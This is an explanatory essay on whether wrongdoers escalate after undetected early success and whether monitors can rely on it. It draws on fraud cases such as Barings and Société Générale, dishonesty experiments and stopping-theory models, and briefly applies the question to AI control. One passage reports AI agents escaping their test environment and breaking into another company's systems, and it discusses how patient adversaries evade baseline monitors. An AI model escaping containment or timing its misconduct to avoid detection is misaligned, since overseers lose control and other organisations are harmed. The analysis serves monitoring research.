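# Overreach After Early Success: Do Adversaries Betray Themselves, and Can Monitors Use It?

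## What overreach after early success means

Overreach after early success is a pattern in which someone secretly breaks a rule, gets away with it, and then goes so much further that others notice. Fraud investigators, computer security teams and AI safety researchers have each encountered versions of it. It matters to anyone who monitors for wrongdoing, because a wrongdoer who reliably goes too far is a much smaller problem than one who knows when to stop.

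Suppose a clerk at a small firm steals 50 dollars from its account, and nobody asks about it. A month later she takes 200. Then she takes 5,000, and the firm can't pay a supplier. The owner goes through a year of bank statements to find out why. He finds the 5,000, and because he is looking, he also finds the 200 and the 50, which he would otherwise never have noticed.

The clerk is an adversary, which here means a person, group or AI system that pursues aims its overseer forbids and would stop if it saw them. Her first theft was an early success: a first forbidden act that achieves its aim and draws no response. The obvious moral of the story is that thieves give themselves away, but that moral runs together three separate claims:

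- Adversaries escalate after success.
- Escalation makes them easier to detect.
- A monitor, such as the owner, can rely on this.

Any of these claims can fail while the others hold. Perhaps ten clerks at ten firms each stole 50 dollars and nine stopped there. Perhaps most thieves do escalate, but gain more control over the books as they go, so the large thefts are no easier to see than the small ones. And even if thieves usually escalate and become more visible, an owner who relies on this loses the 5,000 dollars before he learns anything, and never learns about the clerk who stays at 50.

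### Escalation and overreach

Escalation is a rise in the size, frequency or severity of forbidden acts over time. One can rise without the others. A clerk who goes from stealing 50 dollars a month to 50 dollars a week has escalated, though no single theft has grown. Overreach is escalation beyond the point that serves the adversary's own aims, given the true risk of detection. Complete records would be enough to establish escalation, but to establish overreach an observer would also have to know what the adversary wanted and how likely detection actually was.

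Suppose detection would cost the clerk 100,000 dollars in lost wages, repayments and legal trouble. At a firm with very lax checks, a 5,000-dollar theft might carry a 1 percent risk of detection. The expected cost is then 1,000 dollars, so she comes out 4,000 ahead on average, far more than the 200-dollar theft could bring her. She has escalated to a hundred times her first theft without overreaching, because the risk is low. At a firm where the true risk is 20 percent, the same theft has an expected cost of 20,000 dollars and leaves her 15,000 worse off on average, so she has overreached regardless of what she believed about the risk.

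More generally, if $x$ is the amount she takes, $p(x)$ the true probability that taking it leads to detection, and $L$ what detection would cost her, then her interests are best served by the $x$ that makes $x - p(x)L$ largest. Taking more than that is overreach. (This treats each theft as a one-off and money as her only aim. A clerk who would lose a steady income from future thefts has more to protect, and one who is leaving the country tomorrow has less.)

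Detection therefore does not prove overreach, because a thief who takes only a 1 percent risk of being caught will sometimes be caught. Nor does escape rule it out, since a thief who foolishly takes a 20 percent risk will usually get away. Neither the thief nor the researcher usually knows the true risk, so most studies in this area measure escalation at best, and readers infer the overreach.

Even escalation is hard to measure. *The Criminal Career* (2002), a Danish study that followed offenders over time, treats it as an assumption to test. The study traces some of the idea's appeal to the fact that many murderers have a long record of lesser crimes, which makes the murder look like the peak of a career. Working backwards from murders misses the people with the same petty record who never went further, just as the story of the clerk leaves out the clerks who stopped.

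Following offenders forward in time gives a more mixed picture. Liu, Francis and Soothill's (2011) *Longitudinal Study of Escalation in Crime Seriousness* followed people born in 1953 with convictions in England and Wales until 1999, and scored the seriousness of their offences from one conviction to the next. Seriousness tended to fall with age but rise with the number of convictions. *Modelling escalation in crime seriousness* sorts offenders into three groups. The largest shows this combination, but in the other two the number of convictions makes no significant difference, so escalation is apparently not general among offenders.

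These studies also don't match the pattern at issue, because a conviction is close to the opposite of an early success. Rising seriousness from one conviction to the next is evidence of how people behave after they have been caught, and the record leaves out whatever they got away with in between.

### Four causes of escalation

Several quite different things could take a clerk from 50 dollars to 5,000:

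- Her beliefs about risk may change, because each theft that draws no response is some evidence that nobody is checking.
- She may habituate, so that the guilt or fear that limited her first theft has faded by the third.
- The scheme may have to grow to stay hidden, as when she must take more money to cover the gap that the last theft left.
- She may have planned on the 5,000 all along, and taken the small sums only to see whether anyone was watching.

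These have different consequences for overreach. Someone who revises her beliefs may be revising them correctly, and she overreaches only if she reads too much into a few quiet months. Habituation is more dangerous for her, since her guilt or fear can fade whether or not the true risk has. In a scheme that must grow, stopping may expose her, so the larger theft can be her best remaining option even when it is a bad one. The clerk with a plan already wanted to take more, and she used early success only to decide when to go ahead.

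In experiments on lying, whether people become more dishonest over time seems to depend on circumstances. Psychologists speak of a moral slippery slope when small unethical acts lead to more frequent or larger ones. Garrett and colleagues found such a slope, and *Cognitive load promotes honesty* reports that they explained it by habituation to the bad feeling that dishonesty causes. But in that paper's own first experiment, dishonesty tended to decline over time. The paper suggests that the difference may be due to how participants were paid. Garrett's participants earned money from one randomly chosen trial, whereas those in the newer experiment earned money from every correct trial.

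Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, tested that difference directly. They had 76 students throw virtual dice for 20 rounds and report their own results, with higher numbers earning more. The students believed that nobody could check their first throws, but the program stored them. Among the 38 students whose pay depended on one random round, the share who lied rose over the rounds. Among the 38 who were paid for the total of all rounds, it rose and then fell. Neither group faced consequences for lying during the task, so if getting away with it were enough to cause escalation, lying should have kept rising in both. These results call for caution because the sums were small and the participants were students who had come for the money. The study also measured whether people lied in a given round, so it can show lies becoming more common but not getting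 bigger.

### What a monitor does

A monitor is any person, rule or program that watches behaviour and can raise an alarm. The owner reading his bank statements is one, and so is a rule that holds any payment above a set amount until a second person approves it.

To spot odd behaviour, a monitor usually needs a baseline, a record of what is normal. If the clerk's ordinary withdrawals run from 20 to 80 dollars, a theft of 50 doesn't stand out, 200 looks a little strange, and 5,000 is obvious. SRI, a research institute, used this idea in NIDES, a system for detecting computer intrusions. Its statistical component keeps a profile of normal behaviour for each user, and for groups, remote computers and the system as a whole, and it flags activity that departs significantly from the profile. It also keeps updating its profiles, which is sensible because honest people's habits change. But if the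 thefts grow slowly enough, the system may come to treat them as normal.

Stealing often can expose a thief, just as stealing large amounts can. If each theft has an independent 2 percent chance of being discovered, a clerk who steals 50 times has about a 64 percent chance of being caught at least once, even if she never takes more than 50 dollars at a time. So a thief who is caught after a long series of thefts has not necessarily escalated in any way.

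Monitors can also raise false alarms, which are alarms triggered by honest behaviour, such as a clerk paying 5,000 dollars for an emergency repair. The entry *False Positive* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the same mistake in security as "incorrectly classifying benign activity as malicious."

How much false alarms matter depends on the base rate, the share of all watched accounts, users or agents that are hostile. Suppose a company has 10,000 clerks, ten of whom steal, a base rate of one in a thousand. Its monitor flags 90 percent of the thieves and 1 percent of the honest clerks. On average it will flag nine thieves and about a hundred honest people, so an alarm is right roughly one time in twelve. Most alarms are false, despite the monitor's low error rate, because honest clerks far outnumber thieves.

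Escalation could help here. Suppose the company looks only for unexplained shortfalls of 5,000 dollars or more, and honest error produces one of those for one clerk in 10,000. Now there is about one false alarm in total, and most alarms are worth acting on, provided at least a few of the thieves steal that much. But if only three of the ten ever take 5,000 dollars, the monitor misses the other seven. The company's alarms are more reliable, but it has to wait for large losses and stops looking for small thieves. A look-back review, a search of old records prompted by a new alarm, uncovers some of what the monitor missed, as it did for the clerk's employer, but it works only on people who have set off an alarm.

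### What the different fields can contribute

Fraud research has the most cases. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, has collected nearly 25,000 since 1996 from investigators who worked on them. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds by people against their employers, in 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection.

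The ACFE figures don't establish that fraudsters escalate. Frauds that came to light within six months had a median loss of 40,000 dollars, those that ran for seven to twelve months 100,000, and those that ran for more than five years 1.115 million. But someone who stole the same amount every month would also have a larger total after five years. Dividing each median loss by the midpoint of its range of durations gives a rough monthly rate, which doesn't rise steadily. It is about 13,000 dollars for the shortest frauds, 8,000 for those of 19 to 24 months, and 15,000 for those of 49 to 60 months. The higher rate among the longest frauds could reflect escalation or a difference in who commits them. Owners and executives had a median loss of 475,000 dollars over 23 months, against 50,000 over 8 months for ordinary employees. Telling these explanations apart would require the sequence of thefts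 within each case.

Taking money faster doesn't guarantee earlier detection. In the same data, frauds by three or more people caused a median loss of 324,000 dollars and frauds by one person 55,000, yet both lasted a median of 12 months. Groups may well be better at hiding fraud, so escalation could still make a given adversary easier to detect. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. In such cases the monitor is a colleague or a customer, who may have noticed something other than an unusual sum.

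The ACFE acknowledges that its data do not cover all occupational fraud, and they include only cases that somebody discovered. Adversaries who limit or delay their forbidden acts to stay undetected are the most likely to be missing, and adding more discovered cases won't fill this gap in fraud research. If such people are common, a collection of discovered frauds will make overreach look more typical than it is.

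Intrusion detection, the part of computer security concerned with finding people who have broken into a system, contributes methods, such as NIDES, and timings. Computers keep records of activity on them, and investigators can often use these to reconstruct when an intruder got in and what happened next. The time between an intruder's entry and discovery is called the dwell time. With a dated sequence of events, investigators can check whether the later acts were larger than the earlier ones and which of them set off the alarm.

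AI control research asks whether the safeguards around an AI model would hold if the model were trying to defeat them. This is now a practical question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes AI behaviour that undermines control as already a major challenge to safety testing, and in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A central worry in this field is that careful adversaries will go undetected, and researchers dispute whether a misaligned AI, one with aims its developers did not intend, would reveal itself early or wait.

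## Why getting away with it leads some offenders to take more

Suppose a clerk who steals 50 dollars from her employer begins by guessing that the owner would notice one theft in five. Because she isn't sure of that guess, each theft that draws no response should lower it a little.

One standard way to model this is to describe her belief with two numbers, $a$ and $b$, as though she had already watched $a$ thefts lead to detection and $b$ thefts pass unnoticed. Her estimate of the chance of detection per theft is then $a/(a+b)$. After $n$ more thefts that nobody detects, it falls to

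$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}$$

With $a=2$ and $b=8$, she starts at 20 percent. Her estimate is down to 10 percent after 10 undetected thefts and to 5 percent after 30. (In technical terms, her belief is a beta distribution, and the formula gives its mean after Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of new evidence.)

The larger $a+b$ is, the less she learns from each theft. A clerk with $a=20$ and $b=80$ also starts with an estimate of 20 percent, but 30 undetected thefts lower her estimate only to about 15 percent, because she began with the equivalent of a hundred thefts' experience instead of ten.

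The clerk's reasoning is sound so far. If risks vary from firm to firm as she supposes, clerks with ten undetected thefts do face a 10 percent risk on average. But if the risk is 20 percent at every firm, about 11 percent of the clerks who attempt ten thefts will go undetected by luck, and if they all reason as she does, they will conclude that the risk is only 10 percent.

She can also assume she is safe because nobody has reacted, when perhaps the owner just hasn't looked yet. In the earlier example, he found her small thefts only after the large one, and until then she would have counted them as safe. And if the bank checks large payments more closely, she learns very little about the risk of taking 5,000 dollars from getting away with ten thefts of 50.

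### The burglar problem

An offender who lowers his estimate of the risk still has to decide how much more to take. We can model that decision with optimal stopping theory, the mathematics of deciding when to quit. In the burglar problem, which UCLA's *Optimal Stopping and Applications* attributes to Haggstrom (1966), a burglar can commit as many burglaries as he likes, adding to his takings each time he succeeds. If the police catch him, he loses everything, including any money he started with, and has to retire. He wants to choose when to retire so that his expected fortune is as large as possible.

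Let $m$ be the average gain from a burglary, $p$ the chance of capture each time, and $S$ what he has so far. If he stops now, he keeps $S$. If he commits one more burglary and then stops, he can expect $(1-p)(S+m)$. Going on is better when

$$(1-p)(S+m) > S, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad S < \frac{m(1-p)}{p}$$

UCLA's *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* proves that no plan does better on average than looking only one burglary ahead. The burglar's takings never shrink while he is free, so once they pass the limit they stay past it, and no later burglary can make up for a bad bet now.

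With $m=1$, the limit is 9 when the risk is 10 percent and 19 when the risk is 5 percent. So a burglar who believes the risk is 5 percent when it is really 10 goes on too long, which is overreach as defined earlier. If every burglary brings in exactly 1 and the real risk is 10 percent, a plan to stop at 9 has a 39 percent chance of working and earns him about 3.5 on average. A plan to stop at 19 has a 14 percent chance of working and earns about 2.6.

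But the successes that lower the offender's estimate of the risk also give him more to lose. He has nothing to lose at the start, but by the time he has 18, he is risking all 18 to gain 1 more.

To combine the two forces, suppose the clerk plays the burglar's game while she learns, gaining 1 from each theft and starting with $a=2$ and $b=8$. After $n$ undetected thefts, her estimated chance of being caught is $2/(10+n)$, so the burglar's formula gives a limit of $(8+n)/2$. Each theft adds 1 to her takings but only half of that to her limit, so her takings reach the limit after 8 thefts, and she stops. If she had kept her estimate at 20 percent, she would have stopped after 4. Learning makes her take more, but she stops well before the 30 thefts needed to bring her estimate down to 5 percent.

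This result depends on how firmly she held her first guess. With $a=1$ and $b=4$ she also starts at 20 percent, but her limit after $n$ thefts is $4+n$, always 4 more than she has taken, so she never has a reason to stop. The same is true for any $a$ of 1 or less.

Small thefts can also get her past the point where she'd otherwise stop. If her first 30 thefts bring in only 0.1 each, she ends up with an estimate of 5 percent and just 3 to lose. Should she then move on to thefts of size 1, expecting the same risk, she'll aim for 19. If the true risk is 10 percent, she should stop at 9. (A patient thief might also keep her early thefts small on purpose.)

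All this assumes that an offender who is caught loses everything gained so far. If the clerk has already spent the money and faces a fixed penalty $L$, she should go on whenever $(1-p)m > pL$. Her past takings don't appear in that condition, so they give her no reason to stop, while her falling estimate of $p$ still gives her a reason to continue. At the other extreme, a burglar who would lose a starting fortune of 10 if caught, and who faces a 10 percent risk of capture for an average gain of 1, shouldn't commit even one burglary.

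The risk may also rise as the takings grow. UCLA includes a version of the problem with rising risk and compares it to blackjack, where each card brings the player closer to going over 21. The one-step rule is still the best plan in that version, and a burglar who follows it stops sooner than he would if the risk stayed at its starting level.

Early success can teach an offender about rewards as well as risk. In another version, a burglar moves to a new city where he knows the risk but not how much burglaries pay. A large first haul makes him expect more from the next one, but it also gives him more to lose, and UCLA's *Solutions to the Exercises of Chapter 1* implies that these effects nearly cancel out. At a 10 percent risk, he should stop after about ten burglaries whether the hauls are large or small, provided his total is much larger than his initial guess of what one burglary might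 bring.

### How arrest changes offenders' estimates

Real offenders seem to revise their estimates of risk in the direction the formula predicts. The best evidence comes from Pathways to Desistance, a study that followed 1,354 young offenders from Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years after a court found them guilty, mostly of serious crimes. Interviewers asked them what crimes they had committed, every six months at first and later every year.

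*Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders* (Anwar and Loughran, 2011) used these interviews to compare each person's arrests with the number of crimes they admitted to. It found that being arrested after committing one crime raised a person's perceived chance of being caught by 6.3 percent, compared with committing one crime and not being arrested. A later summary, *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015), puts the average increase after an arrest at about 5 percent and reports that offenders see less risk after crimes that lead to no arrest.

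These changes are small. By comparison, the clerk with $a=2$ and $b=8$ would estimate the risk of being caught at 27 percent after one detected theft and 18 percent after one undetected theft. If the 6.3 percent means percentage points, the young offenders updated as though they had already experienced about 15 crimes, and someone who started with an estimate of 20 percent would be down to about 7 percent after 30 undetected crimes. If it means a proportional increase, they updated much less, and the same person would still be at about 15 percent.

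Anwar and Loughran also found that offenders further along in their criminal careers revised their estimates less. The formula would suggest this, since one new arrest counts for little against a hundred past crimes. Offenders also revised their estimates only for the type of crime that led to the arrest. An arrest for theft changed how risky they thought theft was, but not how risky they thought assault was. If avoiding arrest works the same way, getting away with theft might encourage more theft without making anyone readier to commit violence.

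It is less clear that a falling estimate leads to more crime. Loughran and colleagues report that among offenders who put their risk of being caught between 30 and 90 percent, those who saw more risk were less likely to offend. Below 30 percent, perceived risk had no detectable effect. The clerk's estimate was below 30 percent throughout, falling from 20 percent to 5. If she resembled these offenders, her growing confidence might not change how likely she was to steal. It could still change how much she took, but this analysis did not measure that.

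Most experienced offenders probably belong in that low range. The young people on probation averaged 0.63 new arrests a year and admitted to 8.3 offences a year, or roughly one arrest for every 13 offences. Those sent to institutions had about one for every nine. These figures are rough because one arrest can cover several offences and people may not admit to all of them, but an offender who learned the true risk would probably estimate it at well below 30 percent.

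For crimes that bring in money, the perceived risk of being caught deterred offenders more when they were less sure of their estimate, at least when that risk seemed low. A long run of undetected thefts could therefore embolden someone both by lowering their estimate and by making them surer of it.

Applying this evidence to early success has two main problems. Everyone in the study had already been caught at least once, so it doesn't show how people who have never been caught behave. The offenders also weren't randomly assigned to arrest or escape. The most frequent offenders reported lower risks and higher rewards from crime than the others, and the gap remained after three years. Experience may have taught them this, or they may have offended more because they had always seen crime that way.

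Some evidence also comes from white-collar crime. In the interviews for *Exploring the path to corruption*, most participants had concluded from their own experience and from what other people told them that they wouldn't be caught. Someone can therefore get a low estimate of the risk from colleagues before committing a first offence.

### Experiments on gradual dishonesty

Bernie Madoff, who stole billions from investors, gave Vanity Fair a different explanation. He said he began by taking a little. "You get comfortable with that, and before you know it, it snowballs." His scheme had to keep growing to stay hidden, so his case can't show how much the comfort mattered. Psychologists have tried to isolate its effect in the laboratory.

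*The Slippery Slope* (2015), by David Welsh and colleagues, reports four studies. In one, described by the Association for Psychological Science in *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes let the researchers identify later who had taken too much. One group could earn $2.50 per correct answer in every round. A second group earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 per correct answer in the third. A third group's pay per correct answer rose from $0.25 to $1.00 to $2.50, and this group cheated at about double the rate of the others.

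The students on a constant 2.50 cheated less than the gradual group, even though they'd had just as many rounds in which nobody challenged them and had more to gain from cheating in those rounds. This suggests that going unchallenged isn't enough on its own to make people bolder. Welsh's explanation is moral disengagement, in which people find excuses that let them do wrong without feeling bad about it. Small offences are easier to excuse, and each excuse makes the next one easier. But perceived risk seems to matter as well. In another of the studies, the team prevented the cheating by getting participants to think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had the chance to cheat.

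Two of Welsh's other studies used a task in which dots appear on either side of a line and participants say which side has more. One side pays better regardless of the right answer, which gives participants a reason to lie. Reeck and Ariely reanalysed these data in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (2025), looking for people who gave only the better-paying answer through the last tenth of the task. In a study of 92 people, 26.1 percent (roughly 12 people) did so when opportunities to cheat had increased gradually, compared with 6.5 percent (roughly 3 people) when the opportunities appeared suddenly in the last five of 50 rounds. They report the same finding in the other study, which had 207 participants.

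The gradual group also had more chances to discover that wrong answers paid, so ordinary learning may explain some of this difference. The timing of the questions about excuses also weakens the evidence that excuses caused the cheating. The researchers asked them just before the last five rounds, after every continuous cheater had begun an unbroken run of better-paying answers, so these participants may have started cheating before they found excuses for it.

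To look for a cause in the brain, Garrett and colleagues (2016) scanned 25 people as they estimated how many pennies were in a jar and advised a partner, who relied on the estimate. In some blocks of trials, advisers earned more money by exaggerating. According to *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, self-serving lies grew over the trials, while activity fell in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and in the anterior insula. A larger fall in the amygdala's response from one lie to the next predicted a larger increase in the following lie.

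This fits the idea that people get used to lying, although the amygdala responds to many things besides guilt. But the habit doesn't seem to carry over easily when the incentives change. When Reeck and Ariely reanalysed the data, they found that 52 percent of participants ended up lying continuously when it helped them and hurt their partner, 72 percent when it helped both, and 8 percent when it cost them money and helped only the partner. The same 25 people faced these conditions in different blocks. If repeated lying had simply dulled their reaction to it, some of that effect should have persisted when the payments changed.

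Nils Köbis and colleagues at VU Amsterdam challenged the idea of a slippery slope. In their first study, 86 students played company bosses who were bidding for a construction contract and could bribe the official awarding it. Some could offer him a private holiday straight away, which guaranteed an advantage in all the later rounds. Others had to start by inviting him to a banquet, which gave an advantage in a quarter of the rounds, and could then move up to the holiday. Both routes cost the same overall (PsyPost, *When ‘golden opportunity’ to bribe arises, it’s hard to pass up*, 2017).

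Jacobs reports in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* that the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher when the holiday was available at once. The pattern held in three more studies, including one that paid winners real money and one in which real people took all the roles. Köbis suggests that a single serious act may be easier to justify than two, because each corrupt act is another threat to a person's view of themselves as honest.

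Part of this difference could be arithmetic, though, because the gradual route requires two decisions to bribe. If every student had a 26 percent chance of agreeing to any bribe, 26 percent would choose the holiday directly, but only about 7 percent would choose the banquet and then the holiday. The odds would differ by a factor of about 4.8. The comparison also doesn't show what an adversary does after an early success, since severe bribery could be rarer on the gradual route and still be common among people whose first small bribe had worked.

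Reeck and Ariely also ran their own experiments with the dots task. In the first, 19 of 36 students ended up giving only the better-paying answer, starting on average around the 41st of 100 trials. In the second, 15 of 78 ended up doing so. The students answered faster after the switch, which Reeck and Ariely take as a sign that they had stopped weighing each choice. Practice could also explain the faster answers, since the trials after the switch always came later in the task. The label "transition" also covers some people who never changed, because in two of the experiments at least one person gave only the better-paying answer from the first trial.

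They also reanalysed an experiment by Sharma and colleagues (2014), in which 89 people played a rigged slot machine before each of four rounds of the dots task. Between the first and last rounds, the number who ended the round cheating continuously rose from 18 to 31 among the 47 people who always lost, and from 8 to 11 among the 42 who always won. Both groups had the same opportunities to cheat, so most of the rise seems to have come from losing money, or from a sense of unfairness, rather than from getting away with it.

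People may also cheat more towards the end of an experiment because they know they have few chances left. Effron and colleagues (2015) found that people cheated more when they knew they were on their last chance, apparently to avoid regretting a missed opportunity. Reeck and Ariely note that this effect may apply only to series of fewer than 20 chances, so it explains a three-round study better than one with 100 trials.

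### Reconciling the slope and the cliff

Welsh and Köbis may both be right, because they studied different kinds of steps. Welsh changed how much the same act paid or how often people had the chance to do it, while Köbis changed how many separate acts it took to reach a serious one. In the dots task, a wrong answer can pass for an honest mistake, even in the participant's own mind. It is much harder to bribe an official by mistake, and Köbis's participants recognised that the severe bribe was wrong. Köbis also thinks people may be especially reluctant to repeat a corrupt act when decisions follow one another quickly.

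If this explanation is right, dishonesty should grow gradually when the steps are small and easy to excuse and nobody is keeping count, but in jumps when each step takes a new decision to do something plainly wrong. A clerk who rounds up her expense claims might gradually claim larger sums, whereas one who has to forge a signature each time might do it once, for a lot of money, or not at all.

One result from Reeck and Ariely supports this. They showed half of 79 participants a running total of their earnings, and the other half a running count of how often they had chosen each side. The rate of continuous cheating was 45 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second. Seeing the count may have made it harder for people to ignore what they were doing. It may also have reminded them that the experimenter could see the count, in which case perceived risk would again explain the difference.

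Everyone in these experiments got away with it, so there was no randomly assigned comparison group whose first offence had drawn a response. A better test would put participants at real risk of being caught, take away all their gains if they were, and let them choose how much to steal each time. Half of them would know the exact risk from the start, and the others would have to learn it. If people escalate mainly because their beliefs about the risk change, escalation should largely disappear in the group that knows the risk, because they would learn nothing new from getting away with a theft. If people are mostly getting used to being dishonest, the thefts should grow in both groups. The test would also show whether people slow down as their gains grow, as the burglar should.

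## Frauds that must grow and frauds planned to grow

Some frauds grow even if the person running them learns nothing from early success and would be willing to stop. The simplest example is a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with money from new ones. Suppose an operator promises 1 percent a month, takes in 1 million dollars and spends it. If nobody withdraws anything, he owes $1.01^n$ million dollars after $n$ months, or about 3.3 million after ten years.

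Withdrawals don't slow the debt's growth. If the investors want their 1 percent in cash, the operator has to find 10,000 dollars in the first month. He can only get it from a new investor, who will also want 1 percent a month. His debt still grows by 1 percent a month and reaches 3.3 million dollars after ten years, but now he also has to recruit, and the new money he needs each month rises to about 33,000 dollars by the end.

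The operator of a Ponzi scheme escalates by taking more from new victims every month, but he hasn't necessarily become bolder. If he stops recruiting, the payments stop and his investors find out, so he can stop safely only by replacing the missing money.

A trader who hides a loss has a similar problem, since he has to win the money back before anyone finds the gap. He might try doubling his bet after every loss. Suppose he bets 1 million at even odds, then 2 million if he loses, then 4 million, and so on. When he wins, he recovers all he lost on the earlier bets and ends up 1 million ahead. But seven losses in a row leave him 127 million down, and the next bet would have to be 128 million.

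Seven straight losses happen on average only once in 128 attempts, so if the trader can survive losses of up to 127 million, he will almost always come out 1 million ahead. On average he makes nothing, because the rare 127 million loss cancels out the small gains. After 89 attempts, he is slightly more likely than not to have had that loss. Until it happens, his record looks excellent, and Brown and Steenbeek warn in *Doubling* that such a trader can appear highly skilled to his employer and to regulators.

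### Nick Leeson at Barings

In 1992 Nick Leeson began running the Singapore futures business of Barings, a British merchant bank. He mainly traded futures on the Nikkei index of Japanese shares, which are contracts that gain or lose value as the index moves. Barings thought he was buying them on one exchange and selling near-identical ones on another for slightly more, which carries little risk. But he was also betting on whether Japanese shares and bonds would rise or fall, and hiding his losses in account 88888.

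The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) set out the findings of the official inquiry. Summarising them for Parliament, Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, said that the hidden losses had passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994 (Hansard, 1995). They stood at £827 million after Barings collapsed on 26 February 1995.

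Davis (1995), in *Instead of biting the bullet and accepting the loss*, divides the losses into shorter periods, which makes it possible to work out a monthly rate:

| Period | Loss in the period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £21 million | £1.8 million |
| January to June 1994 | £93 million | £15.5 million |
| July to December 1994 | £92 million | £15.3 million |
| January and February 1995 | £619 million | about £310 million |

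The losses accumulated at about the same rate throughout 1994, then twenty times faster in the last two months. But a loss depends on the market as well as the size of the bet, and in January 1995 an earthquake in Kobe sent Japanese shares down sharply. The table alone can't show whether Leeson was betting more or just having worse luck.

Brown and Steenbeek found that from 26 January until Leeson left, his total position grew as his losses grew, and he made only modest sales, at times when he was ahead. That fits a doubling strategy, but both figures are running totals over about four weeks, so a trader who bought the same amount every day in a falling market would also have produced a strong correlation. They also found that between November 1994 and the collapse, trading in Nikkei futures on the Singapore exchange increased after the markets moved against Leeson's bets, with no significant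 effect in the previous four months. This is weaker evidence about Leeson because it covers everyone's trades, and they found no such pattern in bond futures.

Doubling recovered Leeson's losses every time until October 1993. In his memoir, he says that a rising market in July 1993 turned a £6 million loss into a profit, and that he was using the secret account again the following Monday. He told Treasury Today that after the first couple of days "you start to get more confidence because it isn't being found." So he may have been revising his beliefs about risk, as the clerk did, as well as trying to recover his losses.

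Leeson's losses also grew because he was faking profits. He moved gains into the accounts his superiors could see and left the matching losses in the hidden one. This earned him a reputation as a star trader.

By early February 1995 Leeson had won back everything he had lost since the start of the year, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). An honest trader might have been relieved to break even and closed his positions, but Leeson still had more than £200 million of older losses to explain.

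To see why someone in his position might keep going, let $L$ be what exposure would cost him today, $E$ the extra cost if a larger loss comes out later, and $q$ the chance that one more bet rescues him. If stopping means certain exposure, it costs him $L$. Betting again costs him $(1-q)(L+E)$ on average, so he does better to bet when

$$q > \frac{E}{L+E}$$

If a larger loss would make a trader's punishment a quarter worse, he should bet whenever his chance of winning back the hidden loss is above 20 percent. If it wouldn't make his punishment any worse, he should take any chance, however much the bank might lose. His last and largest bets may therefore serve his own interests, even if hiding the first loss was foolish.

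This doesn't establish that Leeson reasoned this way. The inquiry couldn't determine his motives, and he declined to cooperate with it. Brown and Steenbeek point to research showing that people take greater risks to escape losses than to secure gains, a tendency that would lead to the same behaviour without any calculation.

Barings had plenty of warning. In August 1994 its internal auditors recommended that Leeson stop supervising the office that processed his own trades, but Barings left him in charge of it. Managers believed they were lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million as security. The Independent reports that the sum Barings couldn't reconcile on its books grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on 24 February 1995.

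Leeson's legitimate job made some of this look normal. As the Reserve Bank of Australia points out, Barings expected his supposedly riskless business to involve huge trades, high profits and large requests for cash. His managers' expectations were already so high that his escalation didn't stand out.

A shortage of cash exposed Leeson. The exchange required deposits to cover his positions, and on 23 February Barings could no longer pay them. Leeson left the office and didn't come back, and his colleagues then found the account, as The Independent describes. If Barings had stopped him at the end of January, the total loss would have been about a quarter as large, and the bank would probably have survived.

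### Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, escalated even faster, but he didn't have Leeson's mounting losses. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the report of the bank's internal inquiry, makes it possible to follow the size of his hidden positions:

| Date | Approximate hidden position |
|---|---|
| July 2005 | €10 million |
| August 2006 | €140 million |
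| 24 January 2007 | €850 million |
| End of February 2007 | €2.6 billion |
| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion |
| 19 July 2007 | over €30 billion |
| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion |
| 31 December 2007 | none on share indexes |
| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion |

(These are the face values of the shares and contracts, and holding a futures contract takes much less cash than its face value. The first two rows are mainly bets on individual shares, and the later ones are bets on share indexes.)

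In July 2005 Kerviel's manager spotted his first attempt, an overnight position of about €10 million, and reprimanded him informally, but missed the false trades Kerviel had begun using to hide it. Kerviel may have learned from this that he needed to hide his positions better, rather than that nobody was checking.

The jump in Kerviel's position in early 2007 may instead have been a correct response to an opportunity, because the true risk of detection had probably fallen. His manager resigned in January, and nobody directly supervised him until April. In March he approved the results of his own main account. His position grew from €850 million to €5.6 billion in about nine weeks of this period.

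It is harder to explain why Kerviel started again in January 2008. By the end of 2007 he had closed his index positions and was about €1.5 billion in profit. He had no loss to win back, yet he built a €49 billion position in less than three weeks.

Kerviel couldn't have made his 2007 profit of €1.5 billion from the trades he was allowed to do, so he declared €43 million and hid the rest. The inquiry found no sign that he had stolen money, and suggested that he could hope for a larger bonus by adding some of the hidden gains to his official results. If a bonus was his aim, most of the profit was useless to him. This makes him a better candidate for overreach than Leeson, although we can't be sure without knowing what he wanted.

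Hiding the profit also forced part of his fraud to grow. One kind of false entry he used to conceal gains grew from about €63 million in July 2007 to almost €1.5 billion in January 2008. Honest entries of this kind rarely exceeded €1 million, so a simple size limit would have caught his. But the bank checked these entries only at the end of each month, and he cancelled them before then.

The bank did notice other signs. Its inquiry counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades, of which 39 had a direct link to the fraud, 25 an indirect link and 10 no established link. Going by the dates in the inquiry's list, 4 came in 2006 and about 66 in 2007. His escalation apparently made him more visible, but for a long time this did not stop the fraud.

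Staff in several departments raised the alerts, and most followed procedure. In June 2007, one team found discrepancies of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion. It asked for an explanation, heard that someone had entered the wrong trading partner, and didn't tell its superiors. Kerviel also varied his false trades so that he seldom dealt with the same people. Each team saw a problem that it could resolve by getting him to correct or cancel a trade.

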